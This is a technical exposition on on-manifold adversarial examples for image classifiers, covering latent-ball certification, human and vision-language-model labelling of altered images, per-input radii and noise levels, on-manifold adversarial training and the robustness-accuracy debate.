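A vision-language model gives written answers to questions about images, and it can label images at much lower cost than people can. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, the same rating task as their human participants. They estimated that having it rate 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a study with people.

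GPT-4o gave a positive rating to 95.8% of the real photographs. It rated 89% to 95% of the altered images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack negatively, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. These percentages measure how often GPT-4o recognised the alteration, not how often it agreed with the participants. For AdvPP, however, GPT-4o's average rating was +0.50, while the participants' was −0.52.

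Researchers who evaluate image generators have measured agreement with people more directly, though for questions other than class. *Order Is Not Layout*, a 2026 study of how the order of words in a prompt affects the arrangement of a generated image, compared four models with expert annotators on 2,400 images. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) reports agreement as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

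where p_o is the share of images on which the model and the annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, reached 0.81 and the worst 0.47. The annotators chose among three labels. If these had been equally common, the two values would correspond to agreement on about 87% and 65% of images.

Kappa is a better measure than raw agreement when nearly all images keep their class. If people say that 95 of 100 images are unchanged, a judge that always answers "unchanged" agrees with them 95% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

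*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash's ratings with human ratings on 500 pairs of prompts and generated images. The rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 means that the model and the people ranked the images in the same order. A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee correct labels, since a judge that scored every image one point too high would still have a correlation of 1. Agreement was weaker for images that contain text, because the model had trouble judging whether individual characters were correct. Such a model may therefore also have trouble labeling handwritten digits.

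When few images have changed class, even a fairly accurate judge can be wrong about most of the images they flag. Suppose 1% of images have changed class and the judge misjudges 2% of both changed and unchanged images. Out of 10,000 images, the judge will correctly flag 98 changed ones and wrongly flag 198 unchanged ones, so about two thirds of the flagged images will not have changed class.

People can correct these false reports by labeling every flagged image, which in this example is 296 images instead of 10,000. They also need to label a random sample of the unflagged images, because the judge may have missed changes there. If they find no change in 300 sampled images, the upper limit on the rate of changes in the unflagged group is again about 1%, however many images the judge has seen.

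## Sorting counterexamples and restating the guarantee

Researchers use a verifier, a search and a group of raters to check the same latent balls, then have to combine the three sets of results into one claim. In an invented example, researchers draw 1,000 codes from a generator of handwritten digits with ten latent coordinates. People confirm that the image generated from each code shows the intended digit. The researchers then try to certify a classifier f on the ball around each code, which is a box in which no coordinate moves by more than 0.3. They get a proof for 620 balls, a counterexample for 230 and neither for 150.

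People inspect the 230 counterexamples and find that 160 show the same digit as the centre, 45 have changed to the digit that f returned, and 25 are unrecognisable. A separate search, guided by a second classifier, looks for other digits inside the 620 balls with proofs, and people confirm a true class change in 31 of those balls.

### What each group of balls means

| Result | Balls | What the researchers know |
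|---|---|---|
| Proof, no class change found | 589 | f is right about every recognisable image, unless the search or the raters missed a class change |
| Proof, class change found | 31 | f is wrong somewhere in the ball |
| Counterexample with the same digit | 160 | f is wrong about this image, an on-manifold adversarial example |
| Counterexample with the digit that f returned | 45 | f is right about this image, and the ball contains two classes |
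| Unrecognisable counterexample | 25 | The generator failed, and the image is no evidence about f |
| Neither proof nor counterexample | 150 | Nothing either way |

Without the human labels, the researchers would report that 62.0% of the balls are certified and 23.0% are vulnerable. With the labels, 58.9% are certified and have no known class change, and 19.1% (the 160 and the 31) contain a confirmed error by f. The other 22.0% are unresolved.

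The 31 proofs are still valid, but each now shows that the classifier is wrong, because it guarantees that the classifier outputs the starting digit for an image that people read as a different digit.

The 45 balls don't count for or against f. A search usually stops at the first code where f's answer changes, and the same ball may contain another code where the digit stays the same and f gets it wrong. The researchers should search these balls and the 25 balls with unrecognisable images again, accepting only images that the second classifier still labels as the starting digit. Any new errors that people confirm would add to the 160, so 160 is a minimum.

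A real study would probably also find images whose true class changed to a digit other than the one f returned. These count both as errors by f and as evidence that the ball contains two classes.

The 150 undecided balls are not failures. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that a robustness certificate is sound but not complete, so an input without one isn't necessarily vulnerable. More computing time or a tighter proof method might settle some of these balls. Certification by noisy voting never produces a counterexample, so every ball it doesn't certify is undecided.

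At this radius, at least 76 balls contain two classes (the 31 and the 45), so even a perfect classifier could have certificates for at most 92.4% of all the balls. The real limit may be lower, because nobody searched for class changes in the other 335 balls that lack a proof.

### Why 589 is not a proven count

A verifier would need a formula for the true label to prove that a ball contains no class change, and handwritten digits don't have one. The 589 is therefore the number of balls in which one search, checked by one group of raters, found no class change.

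The researchers can estimate how many class changes the search misses by running it on the 45 balls where people have already confirmed one. Suppose it finds 36 of the 45, or 80%. If it does equally well in the balls with proofs, about 31/0.8 ≈ 39 of those balls contain a class change, so the search missed about eight and the count drops from 589 to 581. This estimate is probably optimistic, because f detected the changes in the 45 balls, and the second classifier is more likely to detect changes that f detects. If the search finds only half of the changes in the balls with proofs, the count drops to 558.

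If raters misread 0.4% of clear images, as in the test by Song and colleagues, labelling one image from each of the 620 balls would produce two or three false class changes. Raters may also miss a real change, for example by reading an open-looped 9 as the 8 it started from.

The 1,000 codes are also only a sample, so the 58.9% has a 95% interval of about 56% to 62%. That interval accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in the search or by the raters, and it applies to one trained network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that networks trained from different random starts vary more in certified robustness than in accuracy. The variation is larger than most of the small improvements reported for published methods, and a network that does better than average on one test set may not do so on another. Researchers should therefore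 repeat the whole procedure with several networks before making claims about a training method.

### Five ways to repair the claim

| Remedy | What the claim covers afterwards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller radius for all codes | Smaller changes to every code | The codes closest to a class boundary set the radius for all the others |
| A radius for each code | Changes whose size depends on the code | Someone must estimate the distance to a class change for every code, including new ones |
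| Fewer latent directions | Changes in the chosen directions | No guarantee when other properties change too |
| Abstaining near a class boundary | Codes far from any boundary | Fewer codes have a guarantee |
| A bound on the share of the ball | Most of each ball | An attacker can search for the rest |

The first three remedies need no new proofs for the 620 balls, because a proof for a ball also covers any smaller set inside it. Someone still has to search the smaller sets for class changes.

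**A smaller radius for all codes.** Zhang and Sun found that their upper limit on certified accuracy fell as the radius grew on every dataset they studied, so a smaller radius allows higher certified accuracy. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* reports that, in pixel space, doubling the training limit on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the accuracy of standard adversarial training on unmodified images from 81.12% to 64.93%. The paper attributes the drop to training images that partly show another class but keep their original label, such as a "frog" that has begun to look like a deer. For two of the four training methods compared, the larger limit even reduced accuracy under 16/255 attacks.

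A single radius has to be small enough for the code closest to a class change. If the nearest of the 76 class changes lay 0.05 from its centre, the researchers would have to cut the radius from 0.3 to below 0.05 to exclude it, leaving less than one part in 60 million of each box's volume. If the classes touch, as in Squiggles, some balls will contain two classes however small the radius is.

**Fewer latent directions.** A set that varies only slant and thickness is less likely to contain a class change, and people can inspect it much more thoroughly. At 21 steps per direction, they would look at 441 images per ball for two directions, compared with about 17 trillion for all ten. A class change could still lie between two steps, and the claim no longer covers a digit that is slanted and has a wider loop.

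Researchers can abstain, or withhold the certificate, when a code lies close to a class change. They need a rule that also works for new codes, such as a search with the second classifier, but the rule will miss any boundaries that the second classifier misses. Abstaining can also raise the percentage of balls with a proof without adding any proofs. If the researchers drop the 76 balls known to contain two classes, 589 of the remaining 924 have a proof. The percentage rises from 62.0% to 63.7% even though there are fewer proofs, so the report should also give the number of balls left out.

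**A bound on the share of the ball.** Under this weaker standard, which Mirman and colleagues apply to a line segment, a classifier may change its answer on a small part of the ball. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* calculates how much of the stronger guarantee survives. Take a box that allows each of n coordinates to move by ε, and a tolerance κ for the share on which the answer may differ. For the classifier that does best under this weaker standard, any input that meets the tolerance also has a smaller box in which the answer never changes. In that box each coordinate can move by

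ε · (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

With ε = 0.3, κ = 1% and ten coordinates, this comes to about 0.10. With 100 coordinates it is about 0.01. The formula applies to that ideal classifier, so a trained network that meets the tolerance may have errors much closer to the centre. In the same work, the upper limit on accuracy for high-dimensional data under the weaker standard was close to the limit on ordinary accuracy and more than 27% higher than the limit under the strict standard. The weaker standard is reasonable when changes happen by chance, such as variation in writers' habits, but it offers little protection against someone who searches for the remaining 1%.

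### Training with a radius for each image

Some codes have been found to lie closer to a class change than others, and the most direct response is to give every input its own radius. Most published methods do this in pixel space. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) wanted the radius around each training image to be as large as possible without the ball containing an image of another class. Since nobody knows that radius, they replaced it with a rule based on attacks. The program makes a few passes through the data with the same radius for every image, then updates each radius as follows.

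1. It attacks the image at a radius slightly larger than the current one. If the classifier still gives the right label, it chooses the larger radius.
2. If that attack succeeds, it attacks at the current radius and keeps that radius if the classifier withstands the attack.
3. If both attacks succeed, it chooses a slightly smaller radius.
4. It averages the chosen radius with the previous one, so that the radius changes gradually.

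Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images from 83.20% to 87.26% but lowered its accuracy under the strongest attack from 42.36% to 41.16%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 gained almost 12 points on unmodified images but lost 13 points under attacks of 16/255.

The rule depends on the classifier's mistakes, not on the true class. If an image clearly shows a bird but the classifier is easy to fool, the image's radius shrinks, which weakens the training where the classifier needs it most. If the classifier ignores a real change from bird to deer, the attack fails and the radius grows past the true boundary. Training at the larger radius may then make the classifier even less sensitive to the change. Balaji and colleagues report that the images with small radii were often ambiguous and turned into another class at 16/255, so an image's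 distance to the classifier's boundary is probably related to its distance to the true one. But they judged this from sample images, without collecting labels from raters.

Max-margin adversarial training uses the classifier's margin openly. According to *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023), it minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x, y)) + β · (ordinary loss on misclassified images)

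where the sum covers the correctly classified images and d(x, y) is the distance from x to the classifier's own decision boundary. Training pushes that boundary away from each image until the distance reaches d_max, whether or not the true class changes on the way. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that the method did not improve on standard adversarial training against strong attacks.

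*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) uses labelled data instead. A training image's Voronoi cell contains the points closer to it than to any other training image. The attack finds the ten nearest training images in each other class and uses them to keep the changed image inside the cell. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) applies a similar limit when it tests a classifier. The same idea would work with latent codes, but labelled codes are sparse, so a cell can extend well past a true class change.

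### Certifying with a noise level for each input

In certification by noisy voting, a small noise level σ can't certify large changes, and a large one makes more images hard to classify. Choosing σ separately for each input might ease this trade-off, but it can invalidate the proof, because the standard argument compares votes taken at two nearby points with the same noise. If the noise differs, the votes can disagree inside the supposedly certified ball. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a two-dimensional example where a classifier answers 1 inside a disc of radius 1 and 0 elsewhere. Choosing the noise that gives the largest radius produces a certified radius far above 50, yet at the disc's centre the method picks a small σ and answers 1. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that such methods generally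 get worse as the number of dimensions grows. One early repair brought no notable gain over a single noise level.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that σ can differ between inputs as long as it is constant in a ball around each one. They enforce this by treating the choice of σ as a second classification task and certifying that choice too. For CIFAR-10, they choose σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

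1. The program adds noise to the image many times, at a fixed level at least as large as the largest option. A diffusion model removes most of the noise, and a small network votes for one of the three values of σ.
2. The margin of this vote gives a radius R_σ within which the chosen σ stays the same.
3. The program adds new noise to the image at the chosen level, removes it in the same way and lets the main classifier vote on the class. This vote gives the usual radius R_c = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the probability of the winning class.
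4. The certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

The probabilities that the two votes mislead add up. Sun and colleagues allow 0.05% for each, so the final certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

To train the small network, they calculate the radius R_i that the main classifier achieves on each training image at every noise level σ_i. The training target for level i is

exp(R_i) / Σⱼ exp(R_j)

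If the three radii are 0.0, 1.6 and 0.0, the middle level gets a target of 0.71 and the others get 0.14 each. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the targets are close to equal, because choosing the wrong level would reduce the radius by only 0.1.

The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs certified with the correct label at each ℓ2 radius in pixel space.

| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
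|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for all images | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| σ = 1.0 for all images | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| σ chosen for each image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 over an earlier method that also varied the noise. At every radius in the table, one of the fixed noise levels does better than their method, even though they fine-tuned the main classifier only for their method. The advantage of varying the noise is that a single system works fairly well at both small and large radii. On CIFAR-10, their method took 22.58 seconds per image, compared with 14.07 for ordinary noisy voting.

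The radius is based only on the classifier's margin. The small network learns which noise level gives the main classifier the largest radius, and neither vote measures whether the true class changes within that radius. A classifier that ignores the difference between an 8 and a 9 would get a larger radius than one that notices the difference. The theorem applies to any vector, so researchers could use the method on latent codes by adding the noise to z and classifying G(z), but the radius still wouldn't show whether the true class changes.

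### A radius that follows the true classes

To make the radius follow the true classes, researchers have to estimate D(z), the distance from a code z to a true class change, and choose a radius

r(z) < D(z)/2

The factor of one half keeps balls around codes of different classes from overlapping, as it did for the two concentric spheres. If codes a and b have different classes, the distance between them is at least D(a) and at least D(b), so it is more than r(a) + r(b). A perfect classifier could therefore have a certificate at every code.

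A search gives only an upper bound on D(z), so a radius of half the estimate may still be too large. The researchers should check the chosen radii with a different search and new raters, because the search that set the radii will tend to miss the same changes again. They also need an estimate for every new code given to the classifier, and should publish the distribution of radii, since a count of certified balls would not show how small some of them are.

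### Two wordings of the same result

In the invented example, suppose that the researchers keep the original radius and report what they found. One wording overclaims:

> The classifier is certifiably correct on 62% of handwritten digits, and no natural variation in handwriting can fool it on them.

This counts the 31 balls in which the classifier is wrong, treats one generator's images as all handwriting and presents an unchanging answer as a correct one. The evidence supports a longer statement:

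We drew 1,000 codes from one generator. Around each code, we considered the ball of codes reached by moving no coordinate by more than 0.3. For 620 of these balls, we proved that the classifier gives every generated image the same label. People confirmed a change of digit in 31 of the 620, so the classifier mislabels at least one image in each of those 31. We found no change of digit in the other 589, but our search can miss changes. It found only 36 of 45 known ones. In another 160 balls, the classifier misclassified an image that still showed the starting digit, and 220 balls remain unresolved. These results apply to this classifier and this generator's images, not to scanned handwriting.

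## Training a classifier on the generator's adversarial examples

One can also train a classifier on the misclassified images found by searching a latent space. Stutz and colleagues call this on-manifold adversarial training and use it mainly to lower the error on ordinary test images. Each image keeps the label of the image the search started from, so the method assumes, as a latent-ball certificate does, that no move within the radius changes the true class.

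### The objective and the training loop

Training looks for the classifier weights w that solve

min over w of Σₙ max { L(f(G(zₙ + ζ); w), yₙ) : ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η }

Here zₙ is the code of the n-th training image, yₙ is its label and L is the classifier's loss. The maximum is reached at the image in the box around zₙ with the highest loss, and the minimization adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the loss on those images. Stutz and colleagues first train one VAE-GAN per class, then keep the VAE-GANs fixed. The training loop is as follows.

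1. The program takes a batch of 100 training images and leaves half of them as they are.
2. It runs the latent search described earlier on each of the others, but always takes all 40 steps instead of stopping at the first mistake.
3. It gives each resulting image the original label yₙ.
4. It updates the weights to lower the loss on the whole batch and moves on to the next one, making 20 passes through the data in all.

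The search has to start afresh each time because the classifier's weak points move as its weights change.

Adversarial training on pixels has the same form, but the search adds a change δ directly to the image:

min over w of Σₙ max { L(f(xₙ + δ; w), yₙ) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.3 }

A pixel search adjusts 784 numbers for a 28 × 28 image, compared with ten for the latent search, and needs no generator. The resulting images usually lie off the data manifold, so a classifier trained on them has to learn to ignore noise patterns that ordinary test images don't contain. The latent search returns images that the data source might have produced, so they work like extra training examples chosen for their difficulty. Stutz and colleagues found that training on random latent offsets was not effective, whereas the details of the adversarial search made little difference.

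### Results on letters, digits, clothing and faces

Stutz and colleagues trained five networks for each of several training-set sizes and plotted their test error. On FONTS, a dataset of synthetic letters with a known manifold, adversarial training on the true manifold lowered test error considerably, especially with few training images. The VAE-GANs for FONTS approximated the manifold well enough to keep this benefit. The gain was smaller but still significant on EMNIST, and it largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA faces, where the VAE-GANs imitated the data less well.

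These results support the link described earlier between test error and the success of a latent search. Stutz and colleagues also found the link with other network designs and attacks, though its shape varied. Still, test error is an average over random images, while a search looks for the worst image near each one. Gilmer and colleagues showed with their two spheres that a search can find errors close to typical points even when a huge test set contains none, so a low test error makes on-manifold errors rarer but doesn't rule them out.

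### Training on known transformations

If the designer already knows some changes that preserve the class, the program can search over those instead of over latent codes:

min over w of Σₙ max { L(f(T(xₙ; t); w), yₙ) : ‖t‖∞ ≤ η }

T shifts, shears, resizes and rotates the image by amounts set by the six numbers in t. On FONTS, adversarial training with T is the same as on-manifold training, because these transformations generated the data. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it recovered the gain that had been lost because the VAE-GANs were imperfect, and it did better than applying the same transformations at random.

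This method avoids malformed digits caused by generator errors, and someone can check a rotation limit once per class instead of inspecting thousands of images. The limit is needed because a large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9. However, the method doesn't train the classifier on changes outside the list, such as thicker strokes or a loop that doesn't quite close.

### When the radius passes a true class change

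If the box around the latent code of an 8 includes codes that produce another class, such as a 9, the search is likely to choose one of them, because a clean 9 has a high loss under the label 8. The training loop then teaches the classifier to call that 9 an 8.

In the earlier example, with a class boundary at z₁ = 0 and normally distributed codes, one search with a radius of 0.3 against a perfect classifier would move every code 0.3 towards the other class. About 23.6% of the codes would cross the boundary but keep their old label. Random moves of up to 0.3 would carry only about 6% across.

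Suppose a new classifier trains on equal numbers of moved and unmoved images. Between z₁ = 0 and 0.3, about two thirds of its training images have the correct label A and one third have B. It will still predict A there, but with a probability of only about 67%. At a radius of 1, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones between about 0.75 and 1, and in the matching strip on the other side. A classifier that predicts the majority label would get about 13% of ordinary codes wrong. Real training repeats the search as the classifier changes, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

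The example suggests what to look for in validation:

- The loss on real held-out images may rise before their error rate does, because the classifier first becomes less confident near the boundary.
- The error rate on real images then exceeds that of ordinary training, and the extra mistakes fall mostly between classes that are easily turned into each other, such as 8 and 9.
- Accuracy under the latent attack may improve at the same time. That score uses the starting labels, so it rewards the classifier for learning the wrong ones.

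The practical check is to train at several radii, including zero, and compare error on real images labelled by people. A badly trained generator can also raise this error by producing malformed images, so people should label a sample of the changed training images to find the cause.

Stutz and colleagues saw part of this pattern when they trained with a single VAE-GAN for all classes, whose adversarial examples sometimes changed class. On both FONTS and EMNIST, test error ended slightly higher than with ordinary training. The latent attack still succeeded less often as test error fell, so the wrong labels did not show up in that relationship.

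### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras and colleagues argue that on some data no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In their example, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Many weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation 1, where μ is small.

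With p = 0.9 and 100 weak features with μ = 0.3, the average of the weak features has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 0.1, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 2μ = 0.6 can give the weak features of class 1 the same distribution as those of class −1, and vice versa. The classifier that uses the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The attacker can't flip the sign of x₁ because its two values are 2 apart, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

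No cleverer classifier escapes. After the attack, the weak features point to the wrong class, so a classifier is right only where it would have been wrong on ordinary data with the same features. Each such combination of features is at most p/(1 − p) times as common under attack as in ordinary data. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ therefore has an accuracy under attack of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

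With p = 0.9, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data keeps at most 9% under attack.

Stutz and colleagues object that the attack changes the true label. Suppose a point from class 1 has x₁ = 1 and the attacker has moved its weak features to −0.3. The strong feature favours class 1 by 9 to 1, but the 100 weak features together favour class −1 by about 66 million to 1. By their definition, this point is not an adversarial example, and a classifier that predicts −1 is correct. They reach the same conclusion in a two-feature version where x₁ already disagrees with the label.

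The objection concerns only what counts as the right answer after the change, not the mathematics of Tsipras and colleagues. One reply is that the attacker has damaged the image but the object in it is the same, so the label is still 1 and the trade-off follows. This standard suits noisy photographs better than latent moves. Another reply is that the weak features in photographs may be patterns that people don't notice. If people judge by x₁ alone, the attack doesn't change what they see, but in this example they would disagree with 10% of the dataset's labels.

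The experimental evidence is just as dependent on what one compares. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, measured 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones needed smaller changes before they gave a chosen wrong answer. They fitted the curve

distance = (8.5 + 4.3 · ln(1 − accuracy)) / 100

for the largest change to any pixel value. On this curve, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% shortens the distance from 0.046 to 0.016. They suggest that a classifier that separates dog breeds must respond to finer details, which also gives an attacker more to work with.

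Stutz and colleagues reply that these 18 networks differ in design and training as well as accuracy. When they kept the design fixed and added training images, the test error fell and ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Part of this evidence is weak because ordinary attacks on some of their networks succeeded nearly 100% of the time at every test error, so the success rate could hardly rise. On CelebA, however, they also measured the average size of the change an attack needed, which has no such ceiling, and reached the same conclusion.

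Both sides agree that adversarial training on pixels makes learning harder. On FONTS, it took 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary training. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether more data can always recover the lost accuracy. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) still reported a significant trade-off and cited both Su and Tsipras. By mixing pixel and on-manifold training, Stutz and colleagues could trade some of pixel training's resistance to ordinary attacks for better accuracy.

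### Class-conditional generators on larger datasets

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, compared adversarial training in pixel space, in latent space and in both together. They relied on class-conditional generators to preserve the label and chose the latent radius by the quality of the generated images, setting it to 1 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. The table gives percent accuracy on unmodified images, under a pixel attack and under a latent attack.

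| Training | CIFAR-10: unmodified | Pixel attack | Latent attack | ImageNet: unmodified | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| Latent | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 | 78.10 | 0.03 | 27.53 |
| Both | 79.21 | 49.77 | 28.54 | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

Latent training and pixel training each protect mainly against the attack used in training. The difference is larger on MNIST, where latent training keeps 96.78% accuracy under the latent attack but 2.11% under the pixel attack. Training against both attacks gives most of the protection of each.

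The effect on unmodified images is less consistent. Latent training raised accuracy by 3.4 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10, a larger drop than pixel training caused. Such a drop would be expected if many changed images showed another class, but malformed images could also cause it. Only the generator's class input helps keep the images consistent with their labels, and Maryam and colleagues found that a class-conditional GAN for CIFAR-10 often failed to preserve the class during a search. Human labels for a sample of the training images would help distinguish these explanations.

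Xiao and colleagues also approximate the manifold without a generator. For each class, they find the directions in which its training images vary most and allow pixel changes only along those. They also limit the total length of the change, which helps keep the true label the same. Attacking an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier along the 500 directions of greatest variation reduced its accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for the 500 directions of least variation. Training on examples made with this method protected classifiers less well than ordinary adversarial training on pixel changes.

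They explain why the two kinds of training help each other so little with a model in which each class follows a normal distribution. Let λ be the variance of the data in one direction and L a penalty on the size of the change. The distribution fitted by pixel training then has its variance multiplied by

½ + 1/(Lλ) + √(¼ + 1/(Lλ))

The factor is 1.02 for Lλ = 100 and 2.62 for Lλ = 1. Pixel training therefore mostly widens the directions in which real images hardly vary, which lead off the manifold. If the data lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, latent training multiplies the variance along it by the same factor in every direction and adds none outside it. The model keeps the starting label for every changed point, even where the two classes overlap, so Stutz and colleagues' objection also applies to it.

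### Short searches in StyleGAN

Limiting the length of the search is another way to keep labels correct. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) change StyleGAN's style or noise variables and train the classifier on equal numbers of unmodified and adversarial images. To avoid unrealistic images, they discard any that don't fool the classifier within 10 steps. In their user study, described earlier, people nearly always saw the intended scene or object.

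| Dataset | Unmodified: ordinary training | Unmodified: StyleGAN examples | Adversarial: ordinary training | Adversarial: StyleGAN examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 76.4% |

The gains on unmodified images are about half a point, so a different random start might account for some of them. The protection against other attacks is clearer. On LSUN, the classifier trained on StyleGAN examples averaged 42.1% accuracy against attacks not used in its training, including changes of colour and shape. The one trained on pixel changes averaged 13.0%, and its accuracy on unmodified images fell to 81.2%.

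Poursaeed and colleagues also trained classifiers on the adversarial images from Song and colleagues, and accuracy on unmodified images fell by 1.3 points on MNIST, 1.4 on SVHN and 1.1 on CelebA. They attribute the drop to poorer image quality, since the attack requires two classifiers to disagree. Wrong labels are another possible cause, since people did not always see the intended class in these images.

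The protection is least certain for faces. Gowal and colleagues had earlier limited a similar method to fine changes because coarse ones might alter the label. Poursaeed and colleagues disagree, saying that coarse style changes do not alter a label such as gender. But in their own 2019 work, some faces lost their beards or became more masculine, which casts doubt on that claim.

### Pairs of close images with no label

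The Robust Manifold Defense, first released in 2017, doesn't assign a label to its adversarial images at all. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, search for two codes, z and z′, whose images are close but whose predictions differ:

max L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))) subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2ρ + 2ε

Here ε is the size of the pixel change to defend against, and ρ is the distance within which the generator can reproduce a real image. The limit allows for the generator's error on both images, so a vulnerable pair of real images should have a counterpart among the generated pairs. Training then reduces the difference between the classifier's predictions for the two generated images.

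Jalal and colleagues start from a classifier already adversarially trained on MNIST pixels. They find 50 pairs, take one small gradient step to make the predictions for each pair more similar, and then run five more passes of ordinary adversarial training. They repeat the whole cycle about ten times. The table gives accuracy on MNIST test images under a 40-step pixel attack. All three classifiers were trained against changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.5. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

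| Length of the change | Pixel adversarial training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

The method relies only on closeness in pixels to keep the two images in the same class, but a short stroke can change a digit. If the images lie on opposite sides of a true class boundary, the training step pushes the classifier to give them the same prediction even though their correct labels differ. The tiny drop between lengths 1.5 and 2.5 might mean that the classifier has become very robust, that it ignores some real changes of digit, or that this attack works badly against it. Testing the classifier on digits relabelled by people would address the second possibility.

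The pairs are a very small part of the training. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs push the classifier away from one solution so that further pixel training can find a better one. When they used too many pairs, the classifier could overfit to the generator's artefacts and guess at random, which is easy to see on real validation images.

A related procedure, applied to a gender classifier for faces, found many pairs that mixed features of both classes, such as a hint of facial hair. The classifier gave the two faces different predictions in 57% of the valid pairs before training and 22% afterwards. It also became less confident about faces with mixed features, which is sensible if people find them ambiguous too.

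### Diffusion models

In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) use latent perturbations to train detectors that distinguish photographs from generated images. No perturbation, however large, can make the label wrong, because every image from the generator is generated by definition.

Their generator is the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its starting noise is the latent code, and a text prompt sets the content. For each of 1,000 prompts of the form "photo of a [label]", they adjusted the noise for up to 100 steps until the detector classified the image as a real photograph. They collected six such images per prompt and added all 6,000 to the training data with the label "generated".

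The detector built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, averaged 79.20% accuracy over test sets from eight generators before this training and 94.63% after it. When only the last layer could change, the average rose to 84.07%, so part of the gain comes from allowing more of the network to change. Training on pixel attacks with more of the network allowed to change reached at most 83.49%, so the latent examples also seem to matter. A ResNet-50 detector gained less. Its average rose from 70.18% to 74.13%, while its accuracy on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself fell from 99.30% to 84.11%.

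The method still needs a generator whose faults resemble those of other generators. On a varied set of internet images, the best detector correctly identified 33.93% of the generated images and 90.17% of the real ones. The result does not carry over to digit classifiers, because the starting noise can determine which digit the image shows.

Recent work on object classifiers has also used diffusion models in training without moving their latent codes, so it doesn't rely on a latent move to preserve an image's class. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a small classifier on the internal features of a fixed diffusion model. This takes little compute and gives some robustness, though less than that of the best adversarially trained networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a training signal that aligns a classifier's features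 with those of a diffusion model, and reports that this consistently improves adversarial training.

Latent attacks still work against adversarially trained classifiers. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) perturbs a diffusion model's latent code using only the classifier's scores. At a setting of 60 queries, it cut the average accuracy of four such classifiers to 15.5%, and at 120 queries to 9.6%. An earlier diffusion attack, ACA, left them at 35.4%. These figures count any prediction other than the original label as an error, so anyone who wanted to train on the images would first have to find out how many still show the original object.
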